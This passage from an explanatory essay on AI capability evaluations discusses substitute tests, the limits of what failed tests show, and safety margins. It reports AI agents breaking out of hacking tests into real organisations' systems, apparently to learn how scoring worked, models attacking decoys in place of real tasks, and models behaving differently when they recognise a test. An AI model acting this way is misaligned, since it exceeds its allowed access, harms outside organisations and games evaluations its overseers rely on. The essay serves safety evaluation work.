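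Using a substitute can also make the test inaccurate. If the harmless microbe is easier to work with than the dangerous one, the test will exaggerate the danger, and if it is harder, the test may miss the danger. Testers need experts who know the real task well to tell which is true, and there are few such experts.

Hacking tests are especially hard to make harmless, because the model can act without a person's help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

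Anthropic had similar problems. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, and in September it disclosed another incident. thezvi notes that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the setup and not as evidence of bad goals, and that it later retreated from this letter. The faulty setup explains how the models could reach real organisations, but better-behaved models might still have noticed and stopped.

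A hard enough hacking test therefore requires many of the safeguards that a pass should trigger. If testers wait for the result before isolating the system properly, the test may cause the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI has since cut off internet access for the systems it uses to train frontier models, and it asks teams of its strongest models to try to escape. According to OpenAI, the July incident showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, so it also monitors frontier models in most settings.

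OpenAI also built a harmless test based on the break-in. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with decoys that they could attack instead of solving the tasks properly. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment.

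### What a failed test can rule out

Safety margins depend on the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it fails a good test for it. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this assumption is too strong. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but not that it has no more. They add that tests can't reliably predict what future models will be able to do or how much danger an autonomous system poses.

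When a model fails to solve a problem, we know only that it didn't solve it with the instructions, tools and computing power it had. Someone may later find a better way to use the model. For example, a tester who had only the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 would have badly underestimated Astra.

Even without a better method, a model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed occasionally. A model that succeeds at an attack 3% of the time would fail all of 100 independent attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. Testers who see 100 failures therefore can't confidently rule out a 3% success rate, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

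The best reply is that people don't need a strict upper bound on a model's abilities to make good decisions. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could establish one. It proposed to test models with nearly the best methods available, to make sure that they weren't failing just because they refused to help, and to leave a safety margin. If skilled testers with plenty of time and money can't get a model to do something, an ordinary criminal probably can't either. Such a result can indicate that the danger is unlikely enough to accept, though it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

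Barnett and Thiergart would partly agree. They consider tests valuable and accept that, with enough effort, testers can assess some risks of misuse, but they object to making tests the main way of keeping AI safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved toward this position, since both now also rely on monitoring and on evidence about how their models behave.

A safety margin works best when a company runs the model on its own computers. If someone finds a new way to get dangerous help from the model, the company can restrict it, so the margin only has to last until the company notices and reacts. If someone steals the model, or the company lets anyone download it, nobody can take it back, so the margin has to cover every improvement that anyone ever makes to it. Nobody knows how large that margin should be.
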